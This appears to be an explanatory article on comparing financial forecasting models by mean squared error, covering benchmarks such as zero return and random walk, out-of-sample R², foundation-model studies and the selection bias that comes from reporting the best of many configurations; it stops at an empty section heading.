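# Comparing forecasting models by mean squared error across several markets: benchmarks, selection and statistical tests

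## Mean squared error, configurations and the table of results

Forecast evaluation measures how close predictions come to what later happens. In financial markets, researchers often forecast the next day's return, the percentage change in price from one close to the next. They build several models, have each one forecast the same stretch of past dates, and rank them by average error, usually the mean squared error (MSE). In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) counted the error measures used in journal volumes from 2008 and found that, in two leading econometrics journals, 13 of the 14 articles that summarised forecast accuracy used squared error.

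With several markets and many models, the ranking becomes a large table of small numbers, and some of them will look good by accident.

### What squared error rewards

Let rₜ be the return on day t and fₜ the forecast of it, issued beforehand. Over n days,

MSE = (1/n) Σ (rₜ − fₜ)²

A lower MSE is better. Because errors are squared, an error of two percentage points counts four times as much as an error of one. Some researchers report the square root (RMSE), which leaves the ranking within a market unchanged but makes the percentage differences between models smaller. An MSE that is 1% lower corresponds to an RMSE about 0.5% lower.

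The forecast that does best under this measure is the conditional mean m, the average return given everything the forecaster knows at the time. To see why, split the error into (r − m) + (m − f), square it, and average over the outcomes still possible:

E[(r − f)²] = E[(r − m)²] + 2(m − f)·E[r − m] + (m − f)²

= (variance of r around m) + (m − f)²

The middle term is zero because r − m averages to zero. No forecaster can reduce the variance, and the last term reaches its minimum of zero when f = m.

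The best forecast under squared error is the mean, but under absolute error it is the median. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset whose distribution is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean. A forecaster who knew the true conditional mean had an MSE of 5.07, against 7.61 for a "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Daily stock returns are much less skewed, so the two measures seldom give such different results, but a researcher still has to choose the measure before looking at the scores.

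### Benchmark, loss difference and out-of-sample R²

An MSE of 1.47 means little by itself, since a calm market produces smaller errors than a turbulent one whatever the model. A benchmark supplies the comparison. It is the simple forecast that a model must beat, such as a return of zero or, for someone forecasting prices, the last price. The loss difference on one day is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's, so that positive values favour the model. With bₜ for the benchmark forecast,

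dₜ = (rₜ − bₜ)² − (rₜ − fₜ)²

Three invented days, with returns in per cent and a benchmark of zero, show the arithmetic.

| Day | Return | Forecast | Benchmark's squared error | Model's squared error | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | +0.36 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 4.00 | 3.61 | +0.39 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | +0.09 |
| Average | | | 1.75 | 1.47 | +0.28 |

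Out-of-sample R² turns the average loss difference into a fraction of the benchmark's MSE:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's MSE / benchmark's MSE)

The out-of-sample R² here is 1 − 1.47/1.75 = 0.16, or 16%. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, used this statistic with the historical average return as the benchmark, recalculated each month from past data only. A positive value meant that a regression had a lower MSE than the historical average. The statistic can be negative, unlike the ordinary R² of a regression with an intercept, calculated on the data used to fit it.

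An R² of 16% would be implausibly high for real daily returns. The split of the squared error above implies a ceiling on R², because even the perfect forecast, m, can remove only the part of the variance that comes from movements in m. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, derive this bound and note that out-of-sample R² values in the literature on daily stock returns are typically below 1%. A reported value of 5% is therefore a reason to check for a mistake first.

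Some published tables give relative MSE, which is the model's MSE divided by the benchmark's and equals one minus the out-of-sample R². Tables also differ in their sign conventions. In Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin's formula for the difference between two forecasts, a positive average means the first forecast is worse.

### Configurations and cells

A feature set is one choice of inputs to a model, such as the last five returns, or the last five returns plus trading volume and an interest rate. A configuration is one feature set combined with one model and its settings, and a cell is one configuration scored on one market. Two feature sets and three models make 2 × 3 = 6 configurations, and scoring each on four markets gives 6 × 4 = 24 cells.

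Such grids are common. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) tests 22 models on different feature sets and reports the relative MSE of every pair of models. One of its benchmarks is the HAR model, a standard regression that forecasts volatility from its own recent averages over a day, a week and a month. On the smaller feature set with 2,000 training days, three of the 21 challengers have a relative MSE below one against HAR. The best is 0.983, an improvement of 1.7%, and the worst is 1.210. Most of the models fail to beat HAR here, even though volatility is far easier to predict than returns.

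### Which data fit the model and which data score it

Scoring a model on the same dates used to estimate its coefficients understates its error, because the coefficients also fit the noise in those dates. Researchers avoid this by splitting the history in time order. They estimate coefficients on the training data, choose among feature sets, models and settings on the later validation data, and compute the final score on the test data, which come last. The dates of the test data form the test period.

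With 1,000 days of history before a 250-day test period, a researcher might fit every configuration on days 1 to 750, compare them on days 751 to 1,000, refit the chosen one on all 1,000, and only then score it on days 1,001 to 1,250. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) describes forecasting software that follows this principle by default, with several validation blocks inside the training period and a single use of the test data. The software also uses only training rows to compute the scale of each input and the averages that fill gaps in the data.

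New data arrive during the test period, and the researcher has to decide whether the model should learn from them. There are three common schemes.

- **Fixed window.** The researcher estimates the coefficients once, on days 1 to 1,000, and keeps them for all 250 forecasts. Each forecast still takes in the latest inputs.
- **Expanding window.** Before each forecast the researcher re-estimates on everything so far. The forecast for day 1,250 rests on days 1 to 1,249. Econometricians often call this scheme recursive.
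- **Rolling window.** The length stays at 1,000 days, and the oldest day drops out as a new one comes in. The forecast for day 1,250 rests on days 250 to 1,249.

Under the last two schemes, each test day becomes a training day once it is over. This is legitimate because a real forecaster would know that day's data by then, but Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) warn in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that careless code can also leak future information into training this way. They recommend expanding windows for short series, where every observation counts, and suggest that rolling windows may work better for machine-learning models that don't account for the age of a data point. They use "fixed origin" to mean that all forecasts start from one date, so the last of the 250 would look 250 days ahead, which is different from using a fixed window.

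The window length is also a setting, so a researcher who tries three lengths with each model triples the number of configurations, even if the published table has no column for window length.

### A table with no skill in it

Suppose a researcher studies daily returns in five markets. The returns average zero, have variance σ², and cannot be predicted from anything known beforehand. The researcher combines eight feature sets, A to H, with six models (ridge regression, lasso, random forest, gradient boosting, support vector regression and a neural network). This gives 48 configurations, or 240 cells across the five markets. The test period has 250 days, about a year of trading. The benchmark forecast is zero, which is also the true conditional mean.

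The models do not know that there is nothing to find, so they issue forecasts that differ from zero. Each forecast f is pure noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1σ, independent of the return, of the other configurations' forecasts, and of forecasts for other markets and days. If σ is 1%, a typical forecast is a tenth of a percentage point up or down. With a benchmark of zero the loss difference becomes

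d = r² − (r − f)² = 2rf − f²

This is a special case of a formula that Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, give for any pair of forecasts. The product 2rf is positive when the forecast has the right sign and negative when it has the wrong one. The term −f² is negative on every day with a nonzero forecast, whether or not its sign is right.

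If the forecast is +0.1% and the return is +1.2%, the loss difference is 0.24 − 0.01 = +0.23. If the return is −1.2%, it is −0.24 − 0.01 = −0.25. For a forecaster who gets the direction right half the time, the loss difference therefore averages −0.01 a day.

The product averages zero because f is unrelated to r, and f² averages (0.1σ)² = 0.01σ². The benchmark's MSE is σ², so the expected loss difference is −1% of the benchmark's MSE, and a useless configuration should score an out-of-sample R² of about −1%. Clark and West (2005), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference*, showed the same tendency for estimated regressions compared with a forecast of no change. When returns are unpredictable, the regression's MSE in a sample should be larger than that of the no-change forecast.

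One year of data, however, gives only a rough estimate of that −1%. The variance of 2rf is 4 × σ² × 0.01σ² = 0.04σ⁴, and the f² term adds 0.0002σ⁴ if the forecasts are normally distributed. The daily loss difference therefore has a standard deviation of 0.2005σ², about twenty times its mean. Averaging over 250 independent days divides this by √250, about 15.8, giving a standard error of 0.0127σ², or about 1.3% of the benchmark's MSE.

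A cell will therefore finish above zero if chance raises it by more than 0.8 standard errors. This will happen in about 52 of the 240 cells, a little over a fifth. Here are five of the 48 rows, with out-of-sample R² in per cent.

| Configuration | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ridge regression | −0.4 | −2.1 | +0.7 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.86 |
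| B, random forest | −1.9 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −1.14 |
| C, gradient boosting | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.32 |
| F, neural network | −1.3 | −0.8 | −2.4 | +2.6 | −0.5 | −0.48 |
| H, lasso | −0.7 | −3.1 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1.44 |

The row for C with gradient boosting has the highest average of all 48 rows, and the +2.6 for F with the neural network is the highest of all 240 cells. A researcher could truthfully write that gradient boosting on feature set C beat the benchmark on average and in three of the five markets, but that configuration's expected score on the next year's data is still −1%.

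Real skill would be hard to pick out in the same table. If a forecast equalled the true conditional mean, and that mean had a standard deviation of 0.1σ, its expected out-of-sample R² would be +1%, about as much as anyone hopes for in daily stock returns. The standard error over 250 days would again be about 1.3%, so the table would show a negative R² for many forecasts with real skill and a positive R² for many with none.

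Actual results are mixed in the same way. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin compared 11 models with a forecast of zero on five American stocks, computing returns in two ways. They scored the models by absolute error, so their percentages are not comparable with those above. The six models already trained on other data beat the zero forecast in only 16 cases, mainly on Amazon and Google.

How much the +0.32% means depends partly on how hard the benchmark is to beat. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares the best configuration from each of several model families on the S&P 500 stock index. The best of these, a recurrent neural network, had an average RMSE of 53.97 index points, while repeating the last value gave 53.16. In squared terms, the network was about 3% worse. A comparison of the models alone would have ranked the network first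 without showing that it did worse than repeating the last value.

A difference in MSE may also be due to chance. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, imagines two inflation forecasts with MSEs of 1.80 and 1.92 and points out that one will have the lower MSE in any given sample, even if they are equally good in the long run. The gap is 6% of the larger MSE, but nobody can tell whether that is substantial without knowing how much the loss differences vary from day to day. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object to treating far smaller gaps in research tables, such as 0.003 in MSE, as progress.

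An improvement of +0.32% would be weak evidence of skill if the researcher had chosen feature set C and gradient boosting in advance, but it is roughly what luck alone would be expected to produce if the researcher picked that result out of 48 rows. The published row looks the same in both cases, so readers also need to know how many other configurations the researcher tried.

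## What a forecast should be compared with

Out-of-sample R² compares a model's forecasts with a benchmark's, so a researcher can raise it by improving the model or by weakening the benchmark. In the table of 240 cells, the benchmark was a return of zero, and a useless configuration had an expected score of about −1%. Suppose the benchmark had instead been the average return over the previous 60 days. If returns are independent, the error in that average as an estimate of the true mean has a variance of σ²/60, so the benchmark's expected MSE is 1.0167σ². The useless configuration's expected MSE is still 1.01σ², so its out-of-sample R² rises to about +0.7% with the same forecasts.

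The previous day's return is an even weaker benchmark. The difference between two independent returns has a variance of 2σ², so the same configuration would score almost +50% against this benchmark. It is easy to choose by mistake, because many forecasting packages offer the last observed value as their standard "naive" forecast, which is hard to beat for prices but very poor for returns.

### The usual benchmarks

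In the table below, r is a return, P a price, y any series and v a variance.

| Benchmark | Forecast for day t | Where it is hard to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Zero return | 0 | Daily returns; single stocks |
| Last price | Pₜ₋₁ | Exchange rates and other prices close to a random walk |
| Historical mean | Average of all returns up to day t−1 | Monthly or yearly returns on a whole stock market |
| Seasonal repeat | yₜ₋ₛ, the value one season (s periods) earlier | Electricity demand and other series with a strong daily or weekly pattern |
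| Tuned simple model | For example, ridge regression on a few past values, with the penalty chosen on validation data | Series with some stable, roughly linear predictability |
| Exponentially weighted average | vₜ = λvₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)r²ₜ₋₁ | Volatility, when only daily returns are available |
| HAR | a + b × (yesterday's variance) + c × (5-day average) + d × (22-day average) | Volatility, when prices within the day are available |

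The first two rows are the same forecast in different units. A model that forecasts a return of f also forecasts a price of Pₜ₋₁(1 + f), and if the actual return is r, its error in price is Pₜ₋₁(r − f). The two MSEs differ only in how they weight days, so an MSE in prices gives a day at a price of 200 four times the weight of a day at 100.

Whether zero or the historical mean is harder to beat depends partly on how many past returns are available. If returns have a true average of μ and a variance of σ², a forecast of zero has an expected MSE of σ² + μ², and the average of T past returns has an expected MSE of σ² + σ²/T. Zero is therefore harder to beat until T exceeds (σ/μ)². For a stock index whose monthly excess return (the return above the risk-free interest rate) averages 0.5% with a standard deviation of 4.5%, the historical mean becomes the harder benchmark after 81 months, a little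 under seven years. For a single stock with an average of 0.75% and a standard deviation of 15%, this takes 400 months.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, measured how much the choice of benchmark matters. They forecast monthly excess returns for almost 30,000 American stocks, with test data from 1987 to 2016, and used zero as the benchmark. When they replaced zero with each stock's historical mean, the out-of-sample R² of every method rose by roughly three percentage points. For a regression on each company's size, book-to-market ratio and recent price trend, it rose from 0.16% to 3.74%, which implies that the historical means had an MSE about 3.7% higher than a forecast of zero. The best neural network scored only 0.40% against zero, so changing the benchmark could affect R² far more than changing the model.

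Gu and colleagues still consider the historical mean sensible for a whole market index, and it has a strong record there. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch (2004) tried to forecast the excess return of the American stock market from dividend ratios, interest rates, inflation and other popular predictors. Of 51 regressions on annual data, 46 had a higher RMSE than a forecast using the average of past returns known at the time. Goyal and Welch had expected the regressions to do at least as well, since earlier researchers had picked many of these predictors using the same years.

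The three-characteristic regression is a tuned simple model. It is a demanding benchmark because years of earlier research had already identified its three inputs as reliable. An ordinary regression on all 920 predictors scored −3.46%, far below both zero and the three-characteristic regression.

Volatility forecasts need other benchmarks, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. A constant variance is easy to beat, and a model that beats it may capture only this pattern. The exponentially weighted average adapts to recent turbulence with one setting, λ. When λ is 0.94, a common choice for daily data, the weight on a squared return halves about every 11 days. HAR requires a better measure of each day's variance than the squared daily return, usually the sum of squared five-minute returns, and the researcher estimates its four coefficients by regression. Pollok (2022), in *Predicting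 Realized Variance Out of Sample*, forecast the daily variance of the companies in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2019 with a range of machine-learning and factor models, and found the standard benchmarks hard to beat clearly.

### Why price levels make almost any model look good

Many published forecasts target the price itself and report an R² above 95%. A random walk shows why such a figure is no evidence of skill. Let each day's price be the previous price plus an unpredictable change with variance s²:

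Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The best possible forecast is the last price, and its MSE is s². The ordinary R² compares a forecast's errors with the spread of prices around their own average in the test period. For a random walk that spread grows with the length of the test. Over n days its expected value is

s²(n² − 1)/(6n)

which for 250 days is 41.7s². Dividing the expected values gives the following scores.

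| Forecast | MSE | R² against the average price | Out-of-sample R² against the last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last price | s² | 97.6% | 0% |
| Last price plus random noise of variance s² | 2s² | 95.2% | −100% |
| Price five days earlier | 5s² | 88.0% | −400% |

The second forecast has twice the necessary error and still reaches 95%. With a test period of 1,000 days, the last price would score 99.4% without being any more useful. Also, no forecaster could have known the average price of the test period beforehand, so it would be an improper benchmark even if it were hard to beat. On a chart, the forecasts follow the actual price closely with a delay of one day.

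### Exchange rates and the last price

The last price became a standard benchmark through a result on exchange rates. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested the three leading economic models of the time, which explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates, inflation and trade balances. The models fitted past data reasonably well. Using monthly data starting in March 1973, they forecast the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a basket of currencies one, three, six and twelve months ahead. The forecasts began in November 1976, and they re-estimated every model each month.

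No model forecast the exchange rate better than assuming that it would stay where it was. Adding a constant drift to this random walk did not generally help, and neither statistical models of past rates nor the prices of forward contracts beat the random walk. The economic models needed next year's incomes and interest rates to forecast next year's exchange rate. They failed even though Meese and Rogoff supplied the true values, which a real forecaster would not have had.

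More than forty years later, the last price is still hard to beat. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025) uses random walks with and without drift as benchmarks, and cites earlier work by Rossi for the view that the version without drift is the toughest. Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) review recent research in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* and conclude that predictability exists but comes and goes, and depends on the currency, horizon and error measure. Engel and Wu report in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* that a standard model fits the US dollar very well in the 21st century, after fitting poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. However, their result concerns fit, and the models of the 1970s had also fitted well before they failed to forecast.

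In their own test, Agyekum and colleagues forecast the monthly exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars with five machine-learning models. Four were ensembles of decision trees, and none of these differed much from the random walk. The fifth, linear regression, had a significantly lower squared error than the random walk, but this is weak evidence because the test period was only 18 months. The abstract also gives the random forest the lowest average percentage error of any method except the random walk, which would put the regression behind the random walk on that measure.

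Another problem is that the random-walk benchmark used the previous month's average rate to forecast each month's average. Meese and Rogoff had warned that successive changes in the monthly averages of a random walk are correlated, and they used rates from a single day for their main currency pairs.

If a price follows a daily random walk and a month has 21 trading days, using the price on the last day of a month to forecast the next month's average gives an MSE about 46% lower than using the month's average. A forecaster who sees only monthly averages can also do better than using the latest one. Successive changes in the averages have a correlation of about 0.25, so a regression on the previous change lowers the MSE by about 6%. A linear regression on past averages, like the one in the Canadian study, could pick up this pattern without being able to forecast the exchange rate itself.

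The same problem arises in oil forecasting. In *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden used the end-of-month price instead of the monthly average as the no-change forecast. Estimating the models with end-of-month data improved them greatly, but they still could not beat the new benchmark.

In *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* (2007), Engel, Mark and West argue that beating a random walk is too strong a criterion for accepting an exchange-rate model, because even a correct model should typically have little power to forecast better than a random walk. This is a good argument about judging economic explanations, but the last price is still the right comparison for a researcher who claims to forecast.

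### Foundation models against zero and against CatBoost

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many kinds of series so that it can forecast a new one without further fitting. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025, revised November 2026) tested such models on daily excess returns. Their data cover 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023. The main test uses US stocks from 2001 to 2023, and further tests cover Hong Kong, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany, the United Kingdom, India and Australia.

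The researchers used the foundation models in three ways: as released, fine-tuned (trained further) on financial data, and trained from scratch on financial data alone. Each forecast drew on the last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns. Every year the researchers used all earlier data to re-estimate the conventional models and the foundation models they trained themselves, then scored them on the following year. The main comparison was with CatBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees.

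They calculated out-of-sample R² against a return of zero and built a portfolio from each set of forecasts. Each day, the portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest, with equal weights within each group. The Sharpe ratio, here calculated before trading costs, is the portfolio's annualised average return divided by the annualised standard deviation of its returns. Chronos comes from Amazon and TimesFM from Google.

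| Forecaster (American stocks) | R², 5-day input | R², 512-day input | Sharpe ratio, 512-day input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 6.39 |
| Chronos (Large), as released | −46.86% | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos (Large), fine-tuned | −17.02% | −1.89% | −0.32 |
| Chronos (Small), from scratch | −3.18% | −0.59% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM 2, as released | −27.96% | −2.80% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM 2, fine-tuned | −529.52% | −146.79% | −0.73 |
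| TimesFM (20M), from scratch | −34.09% | −14.75% | 3.61 |

Every R² in the table is negative, including CatBoost's, so a forecast of zero had a lower squared error than any of these models. With 512 days of input, CatBoost's squared error is almost the same as the zero forecast's, so measuring the other models against CatBoost instead would barely change their scores.

The models rank differently by the Sharpe ratios of their portfolios. Toto, another foundation model that Rahimikia and colleagues used as released, had an R² of −110.78% but a Sharpe ratio of 6.10, close to CatBoost's. A version of TimesFM trained on world returns and company characteristics had a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, higher than CatBoost's, although its R² was still negative.

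Both kinds of result can be true, because the portfolio uses only the order of the forecasts, while squared error also depends on their size. In the running example, one forecaster knows the true conditional mean, which has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If that forecaster multiplies every forecast by k, the expected out-of-sample R² becomes 1% × (2k − k²). This is +1% when k = 1, zero when k = 2 and −80% when k = 10. All three sets of forecasts rank the stocks identically and lead to the same portfolio. Shrinking Toto's forecasts towards zero might therefore improve its R² a lot, but the researcher would have to choose the amount of shrinkage using earlier data.

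The high Sharpe ratios also call for caution. CatBoost's was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 among the largest quarter. Small stocks are expensive to trade, and these portfolios trade daily. When the researchers deducted 0.2% of the portfolio's value each day for trading costs, CatBoost's overall ratio fell from 6.39 to −0.47. This assumption is harsh, because they charged for every position, including those carried over from the day before, but it shows how little of the gross result an investor could count on.

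In the other markets, CatBoost trained on world data with 512 days of input had an R² from −0.24% in South Korea to 6.30% in Germany. The version of TimesFM trained on world returns and company characteristics did better than CatBoost in Germany (7.69%) and India (4.65% against 4.23%). These figures are very high for daily returns. One possible cause is that prices of rarely traded stocks jump between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, which makes recorded returns reverse from day to day without giving anyone a profitable trade.

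A portfolio built from forecasts also needs a benchmark. Löffler (2021), in *Equity Premium Forecasts Tend to Perform Worse Against a Buy-and-Hold Benchmark*, repeated a well-known study whose forecasts had earned investors the equivalent of 2.39% and 2.64% a year more than a strategy based on the historical mean. Compared with holding the stock market, the gains were −0.14% and +0.11%. Löffler recommends reporting both comparisons, because holding the market isn't adjusted for how much risk an investor wants.

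### The same information, tuning and dates

A benchmark can be the right type of forecast and still be unfairly weak, most obviously when it uses less information than the model. If a model uses prices up to five o'clock and the benchmark uses yesterday's close, the model's advantage may come only from the extra hours of news. *Do Carbon Price Forecasts Improve Compliance Procurement?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts the price of European carbon allowances, addresses this by giving all its models the same cut-off of 17:00 London time. The models use an American closing price, which arrives later, only on the next day, and industrial production only after its official release.

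Rahimikia and colleagues acknowledge that the public versions of Chronos and TimesFM may have been trained on data that overlap with the test years. Any such leak would have helped these models, so their poor results are more convincing.

Unequal tuning is harder to see in a published table. A researcher who tries 200 settings for a neural network but accepts the default penalty for ridge regression is partly measuring the time spent on each. In the foundation-model study, the conventional models received more tuning. The researchers tuned several of them on validation data but kept the developers' settings for the foundation models, then tried a few alternatives. TimesFM reads a series in blocks, 32 days long by default. For the version trained on world returns, with 512 days of input, blocks of 128 days raised the R² from about −45% to about −0.7% but lowered the Sharpe ratio by 3.66. The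 comparison with CatBoost therefore fairly describes how these models perform with their usual settings, but it is weaker evidence of what they could achieve after equal tuning.

The two forecasts must also cover the same dates. Suppose that, in a 250-day sample, a model forecasts zero on 245 days and issues no forecast on five crisis days, when squared returns average 25 times their normal level. If the researcher scores the zero benchmark on all 250 days, its MSE is 1.48 times the normal level, and the model's is 1.00. The model then has an out-of-sample R² of 32% only because it skipped those five days. To avoid this, researchers can calculate the loss difference day by day, use only days on which both forecasts exist, and report how many days they excluded and why.

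### Choosing the benchmark before the test period

Picking the strongest benchmark after seeing the test scores looks more honest than reporting the one that makes a model look best, but it also causes difficulties. Chen and colleagues compared their carbon-price forecast with 14 benchmarks at horizons of one to five days. They fixed the forecast itself on validation data, before the test period, and it then had the lowest RMSE at every horizon. Its out-of-sample R² against the last price rose from 1.2% at one day to 15.5% at five.

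The paper's significance tests compared its model with the benchmark that had the lowest test-period RMSE at each horizon. This was a nearest-neighbour method at one day, a random forest at four and a neural network at five. At one day the model's RMSE was 0.976 and the benchmark's was 0.979, so the model's MSE was only 0.6% lower. The differences were significant at three and four days, with p-values of 0.032 and 0.019. The paper states that these p-values were not adjusted for selecting the benchmark on the same data.

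Choosing the strongest comparator in this way makes a win harder, since any of the other 13 would have had a higher error. But the usual p-value assumes that the researcher named both forecasts in advance, and here there was no single rival that a user could have adopted on the first day of the test. The practice is more misleading when a study concludes that a new model has failed, because the best of many comparators will have had some luck. Rahimikia and colleagues chose CatBoost partly for its Sharpe ratio in the test period, so its lead is probably slightly overstated. That selection cannot explain a gap as wide as 6.39 against −0.32, and two similar tree-based programs came close to CatBoost's results.

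A simple solution is to choose the benchmark on validation data. With the split described earlier, the researcher would compare a forecast of zero, the historical mean and a tuned ridge regression on days 751 to 1,000, then use the one with the lowest MSE as the benchmark for days 1,001 to 1,250. The zero forecast is worth reporting as well, because it has no settings that could be tuned badly.

### Forecasts of events

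The same reasoning applies to forecasts of whether something will happen, such as an interest-rate cut by June. Set the outcome y to 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and let p be the forecast probability. The MSE is then the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

A forecast of 50% for every event gets a Brier score of 0.25. If the events happen 10% of the time, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy.

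Where people trade on the outcome, the market price is the natural benchmark. A contract that costs 30 cents and pays one dollar if the event occurs implies a probability of roughly 30%, ignoring fees, interest and the traders' attitude to risk. Suppose a language model forecasts 40%. The market's squared error minus the model's is 0.49 − 0.36 = +0.13 if the event occurs and 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07 if it does not. The model therefore has a lower squared error on average only if the true probability is above 35%, halfway between the two forecasts, so it can do worse than the market even when the true probability is higher than the price implies.

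A fair comparison between a language model and a market must use the market price at the moment the model made its forecast. An earlier price may miss news that was available to the model, and the model could not have used news that moved the price after its forecast. Models trained after the event may have the outcome in their training data. A model with web access may find the price and copy it, which gives a good Brier score and a loss difference of zero, much like repeating the last price of a stock. To test whether such a model adds anything, the researcher can give it the price and check whether its revised probability has a lower Brier score than the price alone.

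### Can one benchmark serve every market?

No single benchmark suits every market. A forecast of zero is hard to beat for daily stock returns but useless for electricity demand, and HAR only makes sense for volatility. Even for stock returns, the calculation with (σ/μ)² gives different results for an index and a single company.

The freedom to choose a benchmark separately for each market is easy to abuse, though. With four candidate benchmarks and five markets, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. In the running example, feature set C with gradient boosting scored −0.3% in Market 2 and −0.6% in Market 5 against a forecast of zero. Suppose the researcher switches to the 60-day average in those two markets, and the average's MSE is 1.67% above that of zero, as expected. The scores become +1.3% and +1.0%, and the configuration beats "the appropriate benchmark" in all five markets even though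 it has no skill in any of them.

A rule set in advance can let the benchmark differ between markets without letting the test scores influence the choice. For example, the researcher could decide beforehand to use, in each market, whichever of zero, the historical mean and ridge regression has the lowest validation MSE. Averaging the resulting R² values still mixes different quantities, since a gain of 0.5% over zero is not equivalent to a gain of 0.5% over a tuned regression. Adding a column of scores against one common benchmark lets readers see how much of an average comes from the forecasts and how much from the differences between benchmarks.

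## Why the best of many configurations looks better than it is

Reporting only the best score in a large table tends to overstate that configuration's accuracy, even when the benchmark is fair. Each score reflects both the configuration's true accuracy and its luck in the test period, and the configuration with the highest score is likely to have been lucky. This overstatement is called selection bias. In the running example, every cell has a true out-of-sample R² of −1%, so the +2.6% for feature set F with the neural network overstates its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

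### How high the best of K scores climbs

Over 250 days, the R² of one cell is roughly −1% + 1.27% × Z, where Z is a standard normal score, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The best of K cells therefore shows −1% + 1.27% × M, where M is the largest of the K scores. To find out how fast the average of M grows, take any positive number s:

exp(s·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(sM)] ≤ E[exp(sZ₁)] + … + E[exp(sZ_K)] = K·exp(s²/2)

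The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The second holds because exp(sM) is itself one of the K positive terms and cannot exceed their sum. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by s gives

E[M] ≤ (log K)/s + s/2

The right-hand side is smallest when s = √(2 log K), which leaves

E[M] ≤ √(2 log K)

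Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives this bound and notes that the scores need not be independent. If they are independent, E[M] really does grow at about this rate, but the bound is noticeably too high for searches of realistic size. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, uses a closer approximation:

E[M] ≈ 0.423·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + 0.577·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eK))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal score falls below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. For K = 240, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.64 + 0.577 × 2.96, or about 2.8. The deflated Sharpe ratio, the corresponding correction for trading returns, uses the same formula to set its threshold.

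| Independent scores (K) | √(2 log K) | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 48 | 2.78 | 2.23 |
| 240 | 3.31 | 2.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 |

The best of the 240 cells should therefore show about −1% + 2.8 × 1.27%, or a little over +2.5%. Most of the bias comes from the first few dozen cells tried. Going from one cell to ten raises the expected best result by almost two percentage points, while going from 240 to 480 adds less than 0.3.

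The same calculation explains the best row of the table, feature set C with gradient boosting, which scored +0.32%. Averaging over five independent markets reduces the standard error from 1.27% to 0.57%, and the highest of 48 scores is on average 2.23 standard errors above the mean, so the best row should show about +0.3%.

A longer test period also reduces the bias, which is proportional to the standard error. With 1,000 test days instead of 250, the best cell's expected value falls to about +0.8%. It reaches zero at roughly 3,150 days, or nearly 13 years of trading.

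### Why search can favour the more erratic forecasts

The forecasts in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.1σ. An ordinary regression with ten useless coefficients, estimated on 1,000 training days, produces about this much noise, because the variance of its forecasts is about 10/1,000 of σ². With 40 useless coefficients, the standard deviation would be about 0.2σ. Repeating the calculation for forecasts with smaller and larger standard deviations gives the following results.

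| Standard deviation of the forecasts | True R² | Standard error over 250 days | Expected best of 240 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05σ | −0.25% | 0.63% | +1.52% |
| 0.1σ | −1% | 1.27% | +2.55% |
| 0.2σ | −4% | 2.55% | +3.15% |

Noisier forecasts are worse on average, but up to a point, the best of 240 scores higher. Doubling the size of the forecasts quadruples the expected loss but also doubles the spread of the scores, and with 240 draws the wider spread matters more. At 0.4σ, however, the true R² is −16%, and even the best of 240 cells should score below zero.

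A real grid usually mixes models with steady errors and models with erratic ones. If 80 of the 240 cells came from each row of this table, the noisiest group would supply the overall winner about half the time, and the quietest group about 3% of the time. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (Xue, 2026) similarly argues that when neural networks are chosen by validation error, candidates whose errors vary more from one historical period to another are more likely to win.

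### Correlated configurations and their effective number

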